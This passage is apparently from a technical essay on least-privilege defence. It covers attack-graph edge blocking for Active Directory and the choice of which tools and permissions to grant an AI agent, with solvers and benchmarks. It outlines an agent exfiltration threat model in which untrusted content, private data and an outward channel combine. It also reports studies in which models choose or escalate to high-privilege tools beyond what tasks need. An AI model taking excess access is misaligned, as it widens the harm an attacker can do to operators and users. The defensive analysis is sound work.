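*Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a defender who can block at most $b$ edges. The attacker starts from one of $s$ entry accounts, chosen at random, as when one employee out of many falls for a phishing email, and takes the shortest route still open. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, so a route of $x$ steps succeeds with probability $0.95^x$. The defender wants to minimise the attacker's average chance of success over all the entry accounts.

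These are fixed-parameter algorithms, which confine the exponential part of the running time to some feature that stays small in practice. If $k$ is the size of that feature and $n$ is the size of the graph, the running time is a function of $k$, which may grow very quickly, multiplied by a polynomial in $n$. The search through at most $3^5$ sequences of removals, described earlier for small dangerous combinations, works the same way.

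Guo and colleagues point to two features of Active Directory. Attack routes tend to be short, because even in a large organisation only a few steps separate an intern's account from the chief executive's. The graph also resembles a tree, because administrators are supposed to follow the organisation chart, with one branch for marketing and another for human resources. Exceptions, such as a human resources computer that reads marketing data, add a few edges between branches. Guo and colleagues prove that short routes alone don't make the problem easy, so each algorithm also requires another quantity to be small.

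One algorithm relies on a small budget and few entry accounts:

1. Pick an entry account and find its shortest route to Domain Admin.
2. If the defender blocks nothing on this route, the attacker's best route from that account stays the same, so set the account aside.
3. Otherwise the defender must block one of the route's edges. Try each in turn, reducing the budget by one.
4. Repeat until the budget or the accounts run out, and keep the best result.

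If no route has more than $l$ edges, the number of cases is at most

$$l^b \binom{b+s-1}{b}.$$

With routes of six edges, a budget of 10 and five entry accounts, the bound is about 60 billion. The real number is much lower, because the defender can block only some of the edges. On a synthetic graph with 5,997 nodes and 18,795 edges, about a fifth of them blockable, the algorithm found the optimum in 5.5 seconds. It became too slow when both the budget and the number of entry accounts were doubled, which raises the bound to about $4 \times 10^{22}$.

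A greedy method, which picks one edge at a time, took only 0.1 seconds but left the attacker with a 48% chance of success, compared with 31% for the optimum. It does badly when two edges are substitutes, because blocking either one alone achieves nothing. Similarly, withholding only S or only P from the office agent leaves data theft possible, so an operator who judged each removal by whether it stopped the theft would see no benefit in either.

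### Shrinking the graph first

A later method scales much better. Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, observe that most nodes in these graphs have only one outgoing edge that is useful to an attacker, so the attacker's next move from such a node is forced. Consecutive forced moves form a chain that ends at Domain Admin or at a node where the attacker can choose between routes.

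The defender never needs to block more than one edge in a chain. The best choice is the blockable edge nearest the end, because other chains may join partway along. The defender can therefore treat each chain as a single edge, so the size of the problem depends on the number of chains, not the number of nodes.

The attacker now chooses the entry account as well as the route, and different edges can have different failure rates. Let $r_u$ be the attacker's best chance of success from node $u$. For a chain that starts with the edge from $u$ to $v$, let $c_{uv}$ be the chance of getting through it, $d$ the node where it ends, and $B_{uv}$ a variable that is 1 if the defender blocks it and 0 if not. The defender minimises the largest $r_u$ among the entry accounts, subject to

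$$r_u \geq c_{uv}\, r_d - B_{uv}, \qquad r_{\text{Domain Admin}} = 1,$$

with at most $b$ blocked edges in total. If the defender blocks a chain, the right-hand side falls to zero or below and the chain no longer matters. If the chain has no blockable edge, the program leaves out $B_{uv}$.

Guo and colleagues compared this integer program with the greedy method and with an exact method based on how closely the graph resembles a tree. They averaged each result over ten trials on an ordinary desktop computer.

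| Nodes | Edges | Budget | Attacker's chance, greedy | Attacker's chance, optimal | Time, integer program | Time, tree method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 | 18,795 | 5 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.01 s | 0.10 s |
| 5,997 | 18,795 | 10 | 0.499 | 0.263 | 0.01 s | 0.18 s |
| 12,001 | 45,780 | 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.06 s | 15,366 s |
| 12,001 | 45,780 | 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 | 0.03 s | No result |
| 3,015 | 12,775 | 5 | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.09 s | No result |
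| 3,015 | 12,775 | 10 | 0.448 | 0.315 | 0.10 s | No result |

The smallest graph was the hardest for both exact methods because it was the least like a tree, so the number of nodes is a poor guide to how long a problem will take. On the largest graph, doubling the budget did not improve the greedy method's result, while the optimal defence cut the attacker's chance of success by more than two-thirds.

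All these graphs were synthetic, because organisations keep their real ones secret. Real graphs may be less tree-like, since the tree shape depends on administrators following good practice, and the organisations most in need of help often don't. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a Microsoft report that 88% of enterprises affected by a cyberattack were not following best practice for Active Directory.

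### Asking an administrator about one path at a time

An optimal set of removals is useless if the organisation can't carry it out. People's work depends on some permissions that look redundant in the graph, so in many companies the security team proposes changes and a separate operations team reviews each one. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an administrator takes an hour to audit, report and block a single edge, which limits a day's work to eight edges. The one-hour figure is illustrative, but it is far longer than the tenth of a second the solver needs.

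Ngo's thesis proposes an "adaptive wizard", a program meant to save the administrator's time. It shows the administrator one complete attack path and asks them to pick an edge on it to remove, then repeats this with another of the remaining paths. It stops when no path connects the attacker to the target, or when it reaches a limit on the number of questions.

To plan its questions, the program needs to predict the answers. Each edge $e$ has a confidence score, $\text{conf}(e)$, which is higher for edges that an administrator is more likely to give up, such as an outdated privilege. The chance that the administrator picks edge $e$ from path $p$ is

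$$\Pr(e \mid p) = \frac{\text{conf}(e)}{\sum_{e' \in p} \text{conf}(e')}.$$

If a path has three edges with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the administrator picks the first edge with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The aim is to minimise the expected number of questions, which Ngo proves is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem).

An exact algorithm, which considers every possible sequence of questions and answers, could handle only tiny graphs, such as one with 17 nodes, 32 edges and 16 attack paths. Ngo compared six faster methods on larger graphs, including one from a real organisation with 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 edges. The table gives the average number of questions for the real graph, with a limit of 20 or 30.

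| Method | How it chooses the next path | Limit 20 | Limit 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Expected to eliminate the most remaining paths | 17.6 | 18.8 |
| Minimum-cut heuristic | Greedy, but only among paths that cross a minimum cut | 17.5 | 18.6 |
| Shortest-path heuristic | Greedy, but only among the shortest paths | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Learned from simulated sessions | 17.7 | 18.8 |
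| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | Learned from simulated sessions | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Restricted lookahead | Looks four questions ahead, with a few candidate paths | 17.5 | 18.6 |

On nine synthetic graphs with up to 10,070 nodes, restricted lookahead needed 3.6 to 4.6 questions on average. It had the best average rank overall, but its lead on the real graph was negligible and it needed about 800 seconds of computing per session. The minimum-cut heuristic did almost as well. Only the greedy method has a proven guarantee, which is that with $P$ attack paths it needs at most $(\ln P + 1)^2$ times the optimal number of questions. This bound is loose, since even with 16 paths it allows about 14 times the optimal number.

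The minimum cut of the real graph had eight edges, so an administrator who always gave the ideal answer would have faced at least eight questions. The additional questions come from answers that remove an edge outside the best cut. The averages rose when Ngo raised the limit from 20 to 30, so some sessions with the lower limit evidently ended with a path still open.

The administrators in these tests were simulations that followed the formula and had to remove something from every path they saw. This rule gave the wizard a large advantage over an earlier method that uses yes-or-no questions about single edges. With ten questions allowed, the wizard cut off the attacker in 459, 504 and 487 of 512 trials on three graphs, compared with 144, 96 and 96 for the earlier method. The earlier method failed because its simulated administrators insisted on keeping too many edges, and the wizard's weren't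 allowed to refuse. A real administrator may find that every edge on a path is essential. For example, the wizard would eventually show the office agent's administrator the combination M, C and S, and the company needs all three to answer its customers.

Ngo's thesis also describes a program that lets the administrator refuse to remove a permission and learns from the refusals. It asks about one permission at a time and describes each by its risk features, such as whether it grants full control or belongs to an inactive account. One answer can decide thousands of edges because the program applies it to other permissions. If the administrator agrees to remove a permission, the program assumes the same answer for every permission with those risks and more. If the administrator keeps one, it assumes they would also keep any permission with only some of its risks.

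The best version needed about 4.5 questions on the same real graph. This isn't directly comparable with the wizard's 17.5, because the second program handles a single starting account and also stops when it finds a path made up only of permissions the administrator wants to keep. Such a path shows that a complete cut is impossible, but the attacker's route stays open. The assumption about risk can also fail, because a backup account may have every risk feature on the list and still be essential.

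### Offering several answers

Another way to get a defence accepted is to let the administrator choose from several. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) does this with AI planning, in which programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, and it makes some facts true and others false. *SPEAR* describes a network in these terms, so an attack is a plan that reaches the attacker's goal, and a defence is a set of changes after which no such plan exists.

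Ordinary use of the network is also a planning problem that must stay solvable. For example, users must still be able to reach the administration server even though attackers can no longer take it over. This treats usefulness as a yes-or-no requirement instead of adding up the value of the tasks that are still possible.

The search starts from the unchanged network and tries sets of changes, beginning with the smallest. It considers only changes that remove a starting fact or a fact that an action makes true, because removing a precondition cannot stop an attack. For each set, it checks how many of a few sample attacks would still work, and it explores the most promising sets first. It discards any set that cuts off legitimate users, since further removals cannot reconnect them. When it finds a defence, it records the set and skips any larger set that contains the same changes.

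In a test network with six servers, SPEAR found 21 sets of attack paths to the administration server and offered four defences, each consisting of two changes. One defence was to upgrade a monitoring program and change a module of the web server. Podder and colleagues have SPEAR offer several defences because the costs are usually unknown in advance. Even a small software update might require retraining many users, and an administrator can estimate that cost better than the program can.

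SPEAR doesn't assume monotonicity, so it can represent an attacker who loses access along the way. Even deciding whether an attack exists is therefore PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. The running times reflect this. On a laptop, finding two defences that blocked every attack took an average of about 3.6 minutes for networks of 10 nodes and 28 minutes for networks of 30. Making the shortest attack at least two steps longer took almost nine hours for one target in the six-server network. These times suggest that the method suits small networks or small parts of large ones, although Podder and colleagues describe it as scalable.

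### What this means for an AI agent

For an agent with a few dozen tools, neither building the graph nor solving it should be a problem. With 47 tools and 200 kinds of task, the integer program from the previous section has only 247 yes-or-no unknowns. Callahan and colleagues solved network problems with more than a thousand flows in about half an hour, so a solver should find the exact optimum for this agent in seconds or minutes.

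The number of capabilities grows quickly if the operator wants finer control. Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents has to cover which tools are visible, whether the current step needs a tool, which arguments the agent may use, how much data the tools return, and what authority the agent passes to other agents. If 40 tools each offer five operations on 100 folders, customers or groups of recipients, there are 20,000 separate capabilities and about 1.3 trillion possible sets of three.

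A solver might still handle the graph, because it doesn't need to list every combination. It can also merge capabilities that play the same part in every attack and serve the same tasks. Once the operator withholds one of them, withholding the others doesn't reduce usefulness any further, so a hundred equally sensitive folders that the same tasks use can count as one. This would shrink the graph much as the chains do in Active Directory. An agent's graph would probably have few such chains, because its tools don't follow an organisation chart. Anything the agent reads enters the model's input and can affect any later call, so an attacker has several routes from almost every node.

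Describing the capabilities is the harder part of building such a graph. At one minute each, 20,000 entries would take a person 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Many arguments don't form a fixed list, since an agent can send mail to any address that someone types. Some dangerous chains can't be listed in advance either.

Approving a set of permissions is difficult even for a small agent, because there may be no single best set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. On Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to services such as mail and files, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions, compared with 3.2% for Google. The alternatives always authorised different operations, so the choice between them affects security, and the paper recommends showing them all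 to whoever approves the grant.

That approver may not look closely at each request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who approves almost every request could easily miss the rare one that matters, and more prompts would probably make this worse.

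With a few dozen tools, acceptance is most likely to be the limiting step. At an hour per edge, an administrator would need more than two working days to answer the wizard's 18 questions. With thousands of scoped permissions, the limiting step is likely to be building the graph, because nobody can approve a removal until someone has described what the permission allows and which tasks need it.

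## How should the usefulness lost with a tool be counted?

Several of the methods so far assign a separate loss of usefulness to each removal and add up the losses. For the office agent, this favours withholding S and P, with a total loss of 65, over withholding F and C, with a total of 70. But removing F and C loses only 55, because T3 needs both tools and the sum counts its 15 points twice.

This error has a limit. A sum of prices counts a lost task once for each of its tools in the removal. If no task needs more than $q$ tools, then

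$$L(R) \;\leq\; \sum_{t \in R} L(\{t\}) \;\leq\; q \, L(R).$$

An operator who picks the safe removal with the lowest sum therefore loses at most $q$ times as much as necessary. That may be tolerable if each task needs few tools, but some tasks need many. Suppose a task worth 30 points needs ten data tools that no other task uses. The sum counts those 30 points once for each tool, for a total of 300, so the operator would give up 290 points of other work to avoid losing 30.

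When tools can substitute for each other, adding up the loss from removing each one alone underestimates the loss from removing them together, and there is no limit to how large this error can be. If a task worth 40 points can be done with either of two tools, removing one loses nothing, but removing both loses all 40 points.

### Tools as shared costs

Operations researchers met the same accounting problem, usually called project selection, in freight. A delivery route needs a depot at each end and one depot can serve many routes, so a depot has no value of its own. *A Selection Problem of Shared Fixed Costs and Network Flows* (Rhys, 1970) showed how to solve a network flow problem to decide which shared costs are worth paying. *On a Selection Problem* (Balinski, 1970) showed that the best selection corresponds to a minimum cut. *Maximal Closure of a Graph and Applications to Combinatorial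 Problems* (Picard, 1976) extended the result to any case in which choosing one item forces the choice of others. Open-pit mining is an example, because a company must remove the blocks above a block of ore before digging it out. *Selection, Provisioning, Shared Fixed Costs, Maximum Closure, and Implications on Algorithmic Methods* (Hochbaum, 2004) surveys three decades of further applications.

For an agent, the tools are the depots and the tasks are the routes. Suppose the operator gives each tool $t$ a risk charge $r_t$, in the same points as usefulness, and pays it if the agent keeps the tool. A task earns its value only if the agent keeps every tool it needs. The operator then maximises

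$$\sum_{i\,:\,N_i \cap R = \varnothing} v_i \;-\; \sum_{t \in K \setminus R} r_t.$$

To solve this with a minimum cut, the operator draws an edge of capacity $v_i$ from the source to each task, an edge of capacity $r_t$ from each tool to the sink, and an edge of infinite capacity from each task to each tool it needs. Cutting every edge out of the source gives a cut of finite capacity, as *Boxing Problem* (2026) notes in a recent use of the method, so a minimum cut never includes an infinite edge. If a task stays on the source's side, its tools must therefore stay there too, and the cut includes their charges. The capacity of the cut is the value of the lost tasks plus the charges for the kept tools, so the smallest cut gives the largest net value.

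The office agent can serve as an example, with these invented charges:

| Tool | W | M | F | C | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk charge | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 12 |

The minimum cut keeps W, M, C and S, so T1, T2 and T5 remain possible. Together they are worth 75 points, and the charges total 50, which leaves a net value of 25. T1 and T5 are worth 55 together, more than the combined charge of 45 for M, C and S. T3 would also need F, whose charge is more than T3 is worth, and T4 would need P, whose charge of 12 is more than T4's value of 10.

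However, M, C and S are a dangerous combination, so this answer leaves data theft possible. A separate charge for each tool can discourage a combination but cannot forbid it. If the operator raises every charge by 15%, T1 is no longer worth the charges for C and S. This removes the combination, but the agent keeps only W and M, and 35 points of work. The integer program that directly forbids the eight combinations withholds only F and C, and keeps 45 points.

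A fixed limit on total risk causes a similar difficulty. If the charges may not exceed 40, the best choice is W, M and P, which scores 45 points with charges of 27. No rescaling of the charges produces that choice, because the minimum cut jumps from W and M straight to W, M, C and S as the charges fall. Puerto and Sainz-Pardo (2023), in *Proceedings of the XII International Workshop on Locational Analysis and Related Problems*, prove that finding a minimum cut within a separate budget is NP-complete. Their approximate method, which also penalizes use of the budget instead of enforcing it directly, finds the best answer most of the time.

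### When the harm comes from a combination

Project selection is easy because only the benefits depend on combinations of tools. If the harm does too, the problem can become hard even when every task needs just one tool. For example, if certain pairs of tools must not be kept together, the operator wants the most valuable set that contains no such pair. This is the maximum-weight independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Choosing which tools to withhold is then the minimum-weight vertex cover problem, because the tools outside a minimum-weight vertex cover form a maximum-weight independent set.

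A minimum cut can't represent this shared harm, which arises when the operator keeps both tools. Both tools are then on the same side of the cut, and an edge adds to the cut's total only if its two ends are on opposite sides. Such an edge can represent a shared benefit, which the operator loses by withholding one of the tools.

The earlier minimum cut for pairs of one data tool and one outward tool avoids this problem by putting the kept data tools and the *removed* outward tools on the source's side. If both tools in a pair are kept, they are on opposite sides, so an edge of infinite capacity between them can forbid that choice. The method also handles tasks that need several tools, as long as each task uses only data tools or only outward tools.

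The problem becomes NP-hard again when tasks need both kinds of tool. The proof starts from any graph. Each node $v$ gets a data tool $a_v$, an outward tool $b_v$ and a task worth 1 that needs both. For each edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, the tools $a_u$ and $b_v$ form a dangerous pair. Two tasks can both be kept only if no edge joins their nodes, so a method that always found the best removal would also find the largest independent set in any graph. T1 and T3 need both kinds of tool, because they look something up and then mail it.

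| What a task needs | Where the harm comes from | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All of a fixed set of tools | Each tool separately | One minimum cut |
| Any one of several tools | Each tool separately | NP-hard |
| One particular tool | Any pairs of tools | NP-hard |
| Tools from one group only | Pairs that join two groups | One minimum cut |
| Tools from both groups | Pairs that join two groups | NP-hard |
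| Anything | Every choice of one tool from each of three classes | Compare three removals |

The problem in the second row is hard because it includes the hitting-set problem as a special case. If each task can be done with any one of several tools and every task must remain possible, the operator has to find the set of tools with the lowest total weight that includes at least one for each task. Most agents have few enough tools that a solver can still find the exact answer.

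### Permissions that overlap

Online services often create this kind of choice. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a program access a user's account without the password. These services offer scopes, each of which authorises a set of operations, and several scopes may authorise the same operation. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations had more than one possible scope.

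MiniScope chooses the scopes for each request. It takes each scope's list of operations from the service's public documentation and places one scope below another if its operations are a subset of the other's. This is safer than going by names, since the operations of Outlook's Mail.Read are not a subset of Mail.ReadWrite's, even though the names suggest they are.

When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the operations it intends to call. Let $y_s$ be 1 if MiniScope grants scope $s$, let $c_s$ be the number of operations the scope authorises, and let $S_j$ be the scopes that authorise operation $j$. MiniScope solves

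$$\min \sum_s c_s y_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \in S_j} y_s \geq 1 \ \text{ for every operation } j \text{ in the plan}.$$

If the answer includes scopes the user hasn't granted before, MiniScope asks for approval. It then checks every call against the granted scopes and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. In tests on ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, this added 1% to 6% to the running time.

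Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors for such services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, including deleting mail. Scopes allowing 32 would have supported every function it advertised, so withholding the rest would have lost no usefulness.

MiniScope's objective has the same flaw as adding up a separate value for each tool, because it counts an operation twice if two chosen scopes both authorise it. Suppose a plan needs two operations, and either one scope of 15 operations or two scopes of ten would cover them. The two smaller scopes share eight operations, so together they authorise only 12. The program still selects the single scope, because it counts the pair as 20. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost model.

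### When there is no single smallest grant

No cost model can settle every case neutrally. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* defines the footprint of a grant as every operation that its scopes authorise between them:

$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$$

Here $F$ is the grant and $M(s)$ is the set of operations that scope $s$ authorises. A grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the task. It is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. Two minimal grants can each authorise an operation the other doesn't, in which case neither footprint contains the other.

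To measure how often this happens, the study used Google's and Microsoft's tables of the permissions that authorise each operation. Google's covers 23,852 operations in 517 services, and 46% of the operations that need a permission have more than one to choose from. Microsoft's covers 919 permissions for Microsoft Graph. The study built tasks by grouping related operations, such as everything a program can do with one type of record, then computed every minimal grant exactly.

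| Permission table | Tasks | Tasks with several minimal grants |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a user at work | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google | 2,822 | 3.2% |

A real agent's rate could differ, since its requests may not resemble these groups of operations. A third collection, of 1,263 services, produced no such tasks, but mainly because its tables record how a program logs in and include little about what it is then allowed to do.

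One Google task is to read the description of a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. Two grants are minimal:

| Grant | Operations | Of which change data | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Suppose the operator gives a score of 1 to each operation that only reads data and a score of $w$ to each operation that changes it. The bigquery grant then scores $142 + 144w$ and the read-only grant scores $504 + 61w$. The scores are equal when $83w = 362$, or $w \approx 4.4$. The read-only grant therefore has the lower score if an unwanted change is more than about 4.4 times as bad as an unwanted read, and the bigquery grant has the lower score if it is less.

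The agent can finish the task with either grant, so the operator can't choose between them on usefulness and has to decide which harm matters more. Microsoft's own risk levels are of limited help. For listing and creating permission grants, one minimal permission reaches 355 endpoints (addresses to which a program sends requests) and another reaches 11, yet Microsoft places both at level 4. That rating is arguably reasonable, since either permission lets its holder give other programs more access, but it doesn't reflect how much more the wider permission adds.

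### Removing a tool and running the task again

Permission tables show which operations a scope allows, but someone still has to know which operations a task needs. PRISM, the pruning method from Luo and colleagues, finds out by experiment. It defines the necessity of a tool $t$ for a task $\tau$, given a set $S$ of other available tools, as

$$\mathcal{N}(t \mid \tau, S) = \Pr[\text{success with } S \cup \{t\}] - \Pr[\text{success with } S].$$

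A sandbox resets to the same state before every run, so Luo and colleagues can remove a tool and measure the change in success rate directly. For the operations assistant that files bug reports about failed releases, removing the tool that reads cloud storage lowered the success rate from 0.93 to 0.05. Removing the tool that creates bug reports lowered it to 0.08. Removing the tools that send mail and delete cloud files made no measurable difference.

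Because necessity depends on $S$, this definition can account for substitutes, but there are far too many sets to test. PRISM therefore uses 512 sandbox runs per benchmark to train a small model that predicts success for any set of tools. PRISM favours runs whose outcome is uncertain, that include many high-risk tools, or that leave few tools available. It favours runs with few tools because the sets of tools finally granted are small, and removing one tool at a time provides little evidence about such sets. The trained model was right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, and 81.4% of the time when only 20% to 40% of the tools remained.

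PRISM then groups tasks into roles that share a set of tools, about seven roles on average. A separate model assigns each new request to a role from its description alone. For each role, PRISM looks for the set of tools $m$ that solves

$$\min_m \ \max_{e \in m} \ \frac{|\text{Reach}(e, m) \cap H|}{|H|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average predicted success} \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the set of high-risk tools and $\text{Reach}(e, m)$ is everything an attacker can reach from tool $e$. This is the closure of an attack graph, with tools as its nodes. PRISM draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first returns a type of data that the second requires, or if text from the first often reappeared in calls to the second during test runs.

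In 200 random checks, the graph contained 93.8% of the tools an attacker reached, plus an average of 0.7 tools per check that the attacker didn't reach. It missed tools in seven checks, all involving credentials that the agent had passed along in ordinary prose. The graph's arrows also can't show that a step requires several conditions to hold together.

| Method | Task success | Tools available | Blast radius |
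|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| Roles inferred from past calls | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Hand-written rules (Progent) | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

How often an agent calls a tool is a poor guide to whether it needs the tool, because agents often call tools to explore and may need a rarely used one to finish a task. Agents given the roles inferred from past calls kept more than twice as many tools as under PRISM, yet failed far more tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced PRISM's removal tests with call frequencies, task success fell to 69.5% and the blast radius roughly doubled to 31.2%.

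In a few cases, agents did better with fewer tools, apparently because they had fewer wrong ones to choose from. The usefulness loss was then negative, which the formula for $L(R)$ doesn't allow. PRISM assumes that extra tools never hurt, so it smooths these cases away.

### Tasks nobody listed

All of these methods measure a tool's usefulness by the tasks in a list or sample. If none of those tasks needs the tool, the methods count no loss from withholding it, so the optimiser will withhold it for even a tiny reduction in risk.

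Suppose an agent has 20 specialised tools, each needed for a different 0.5% of requests, and the operator estimates their value from 200 past requests. The chance that none of the sampled requests needs a given tool is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%, so about seven of the tools will look worthless. If the operator withholds all seven, about 3.5% of later requests will fail, although the estimated loss was zero. This is worse than ordinary sampling error because the optimiser selects the tools whose value the sample underestimates.

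The operator can allow for this by counting a loss above zero for withholding unseen tools. If none of $n$ sampled requests needed a tool, the true share of requests that need it could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 200 requests that is 1.5%, which the operator could use as the estimated loss. This estimate doesn't measure how much each request is worth. A company may restore a backup once in three years, and that one request may be worth more than a month of sorting mail. Somebody who knows the business has to add such tasks by hand.

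Even an accurate list of tasks can leave out permissions needed for background actions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) describes a tool that infers the permissions of small cloud programs from the requests in their code. Some actions, such as the cloud system's logging while a program runs, don't appear in those requests, so the tool can wrongly label a legitimate permission as excess. To reduce such errors, it compares its result with the permissions the developer declared and restores some of them.

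PRISM's success floor applies to an average, so a role can lose a rare task entirely and still meet it. Luo and colleagues warn that success will fall as new kinds of task appear, and that requests for extra permission could become the main burden on staff. Such requests occurred in 6.8% of PRISM's sessions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how readily the user gave lasting approval. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should report wrongly denied actions, delays and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks prevented. An operator could include these in $L(R)$ by subtracting a small amount for each interruption. If someone can restore a tool within a minute, withholding it causes a short delay rather than the loss of the whole task.

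### Can a model predict which permissions a task needs?

Task lists would matter less if a model could identify the permissions a request needs by reading it. The evidence that models can do this is mixed so far, and the results depend on how much of the work the model has to do.

Zhu and colleagues gave models the planned operations and the full table of scopes, and asked for the smallest grant that would allow those operations. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver 70% to 83% of the time, and two open-weight models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The stronger models' grants were usually sufficient but often too broad. For plans that covered several applications, GPT-5's grants authorised 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and Qwen3-30B's authorised 2.19 times as many. Newer models may well do better than these, which date from 2025, but the solver already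 gives the best answer under its cost model and runs faster.

Working from a task description is harder because the model must also predict the steps. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) asks models to decide which files an agent may read, write or execute in 120 terminal tasks. According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), frontier models both left out permissions the task needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't need. Making a model more cautious or more generous would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

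*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same two errors when ten frontier models chose tools for 1,543 requests. The models saw ordinary tool descriptions without privilege labels. Depending on the model, between 45.2% and 66.6% of answers failed, mostly because they included a tool outside the reference set. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate, partly because 22.8% of its answers were empty or unreadable. Claude Opus 4.7 chose too much in 47.2% of cases and too little in about 26%. The scoring may be somewhat harsh because it penalises any tool outside a single reference answer, and a request may have several equally narrow answers.

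Models can also start with a suitable tool and abandon it when something goes wrong. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested eleven models on 544 scenarios, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools that could all do the job. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors. Six models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35.

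Better information reduces these errors. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege to its description. This cut unnecessary use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, though most models still escalated after trying the low-privilege tools first. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped further. In the best configuration, the share of tasks completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

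Training has produced larger gains, but they don't transfer well. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, training raised a small model's rate of completing tasks without excess authority from 64.36% to 98.48% on test tasks built the same way as its training tasks. On the 544 scenarios, its rate of unnecessary high-privilege tool use fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%.

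Models do much better when they only have to judge options prepared for them. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, six frontier models chose from lists of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of the study's risk measures and better on at least one. *SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses models to judge whether a particular action exceeds what a task needs, which is a narrower question than predicting every permission in advance, and reports 93.47% precision and 93.10% recall.

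A missing permission is easier to find than an unnecessary one. It makes a task fail, so an operator will usually discover it in a test run, whereas an unnecessary permission has no visible effect until someone misuses it. An operator could therefore let a model propose a deliberately small set of permissions, run the task in a sandbox and add only those whose absence made it fail.

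## Does granting tools only when needed cost less than removing them?

The removals considered so far are permanent, so an office agent that loses F and C lacks them even for tasks in which they could do no harm. The company could instead have the host program give the agent different tools for different tasks, or it could keep a tool and restrict what the agent can do with it.

### Four policies for the office agent

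The best permanent removal is to withhold F and C, which loses 55 points. Suppose instead that the host program starts a new session for every task and gives the agent only the tools that task needs.

| Task | Tools granted | Parts of the trifecta in the session |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Answer customers | M, C, S | Untrusted content, private data, way out |
| T2 Compile a web digest | W | Untrusted content |
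| T3 Mail a report | F, C, S | Private data, way out |
| T4 Log a bug | M, P | Untrusted content, way out |
| T5 Sort the inbox | M | Untrusted content |

Only T1 combines all three parts, so the company has to give it up and loses 40 points. The company keeps T3, because no stranger's text enters a session that has only F, C and S.

Granting tools per task never loses more than a permanent removal. If a task survives a safe permanent removal, its tools are all among those the agent keeps, and any subset of a safe set is also safe. The task can therefore run safely in a session of its own. In symbols, where the minimum covers every safe removal $R$,

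$$\sum_{i\,:\,\mathrm{cl}(N_i) \cap Z \neq \varnothing} v_i \;\leq\; \min_{R} L(R).$$

The difference can be much larger than 15 points. Suppose an agent has one tool for each part of the trifecta and three equally valuable tasks, each needing a different pair of tools. Permanently removing any one tool makes two of the three tasks impossible, while granting tools per task keeps all three. The choice is also much easier to compute, because the tools granted for one task no longer affect another. The operator runs the closure algorithm once for each task and refuses any dangerous tasks, without having to find a hitting set.

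The company can also split a tool. Sending mail combines two capabilities, writing to approved recipients and writing to anyone else, and only the second lets a stranger receive data. An ordinary mail password allows both. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised. If the host program refuses every address that isn't on the approved list, the agent can keep S. Data can still leave through the tracker tool P, so the company removes P and loses T4, worth 10 points.

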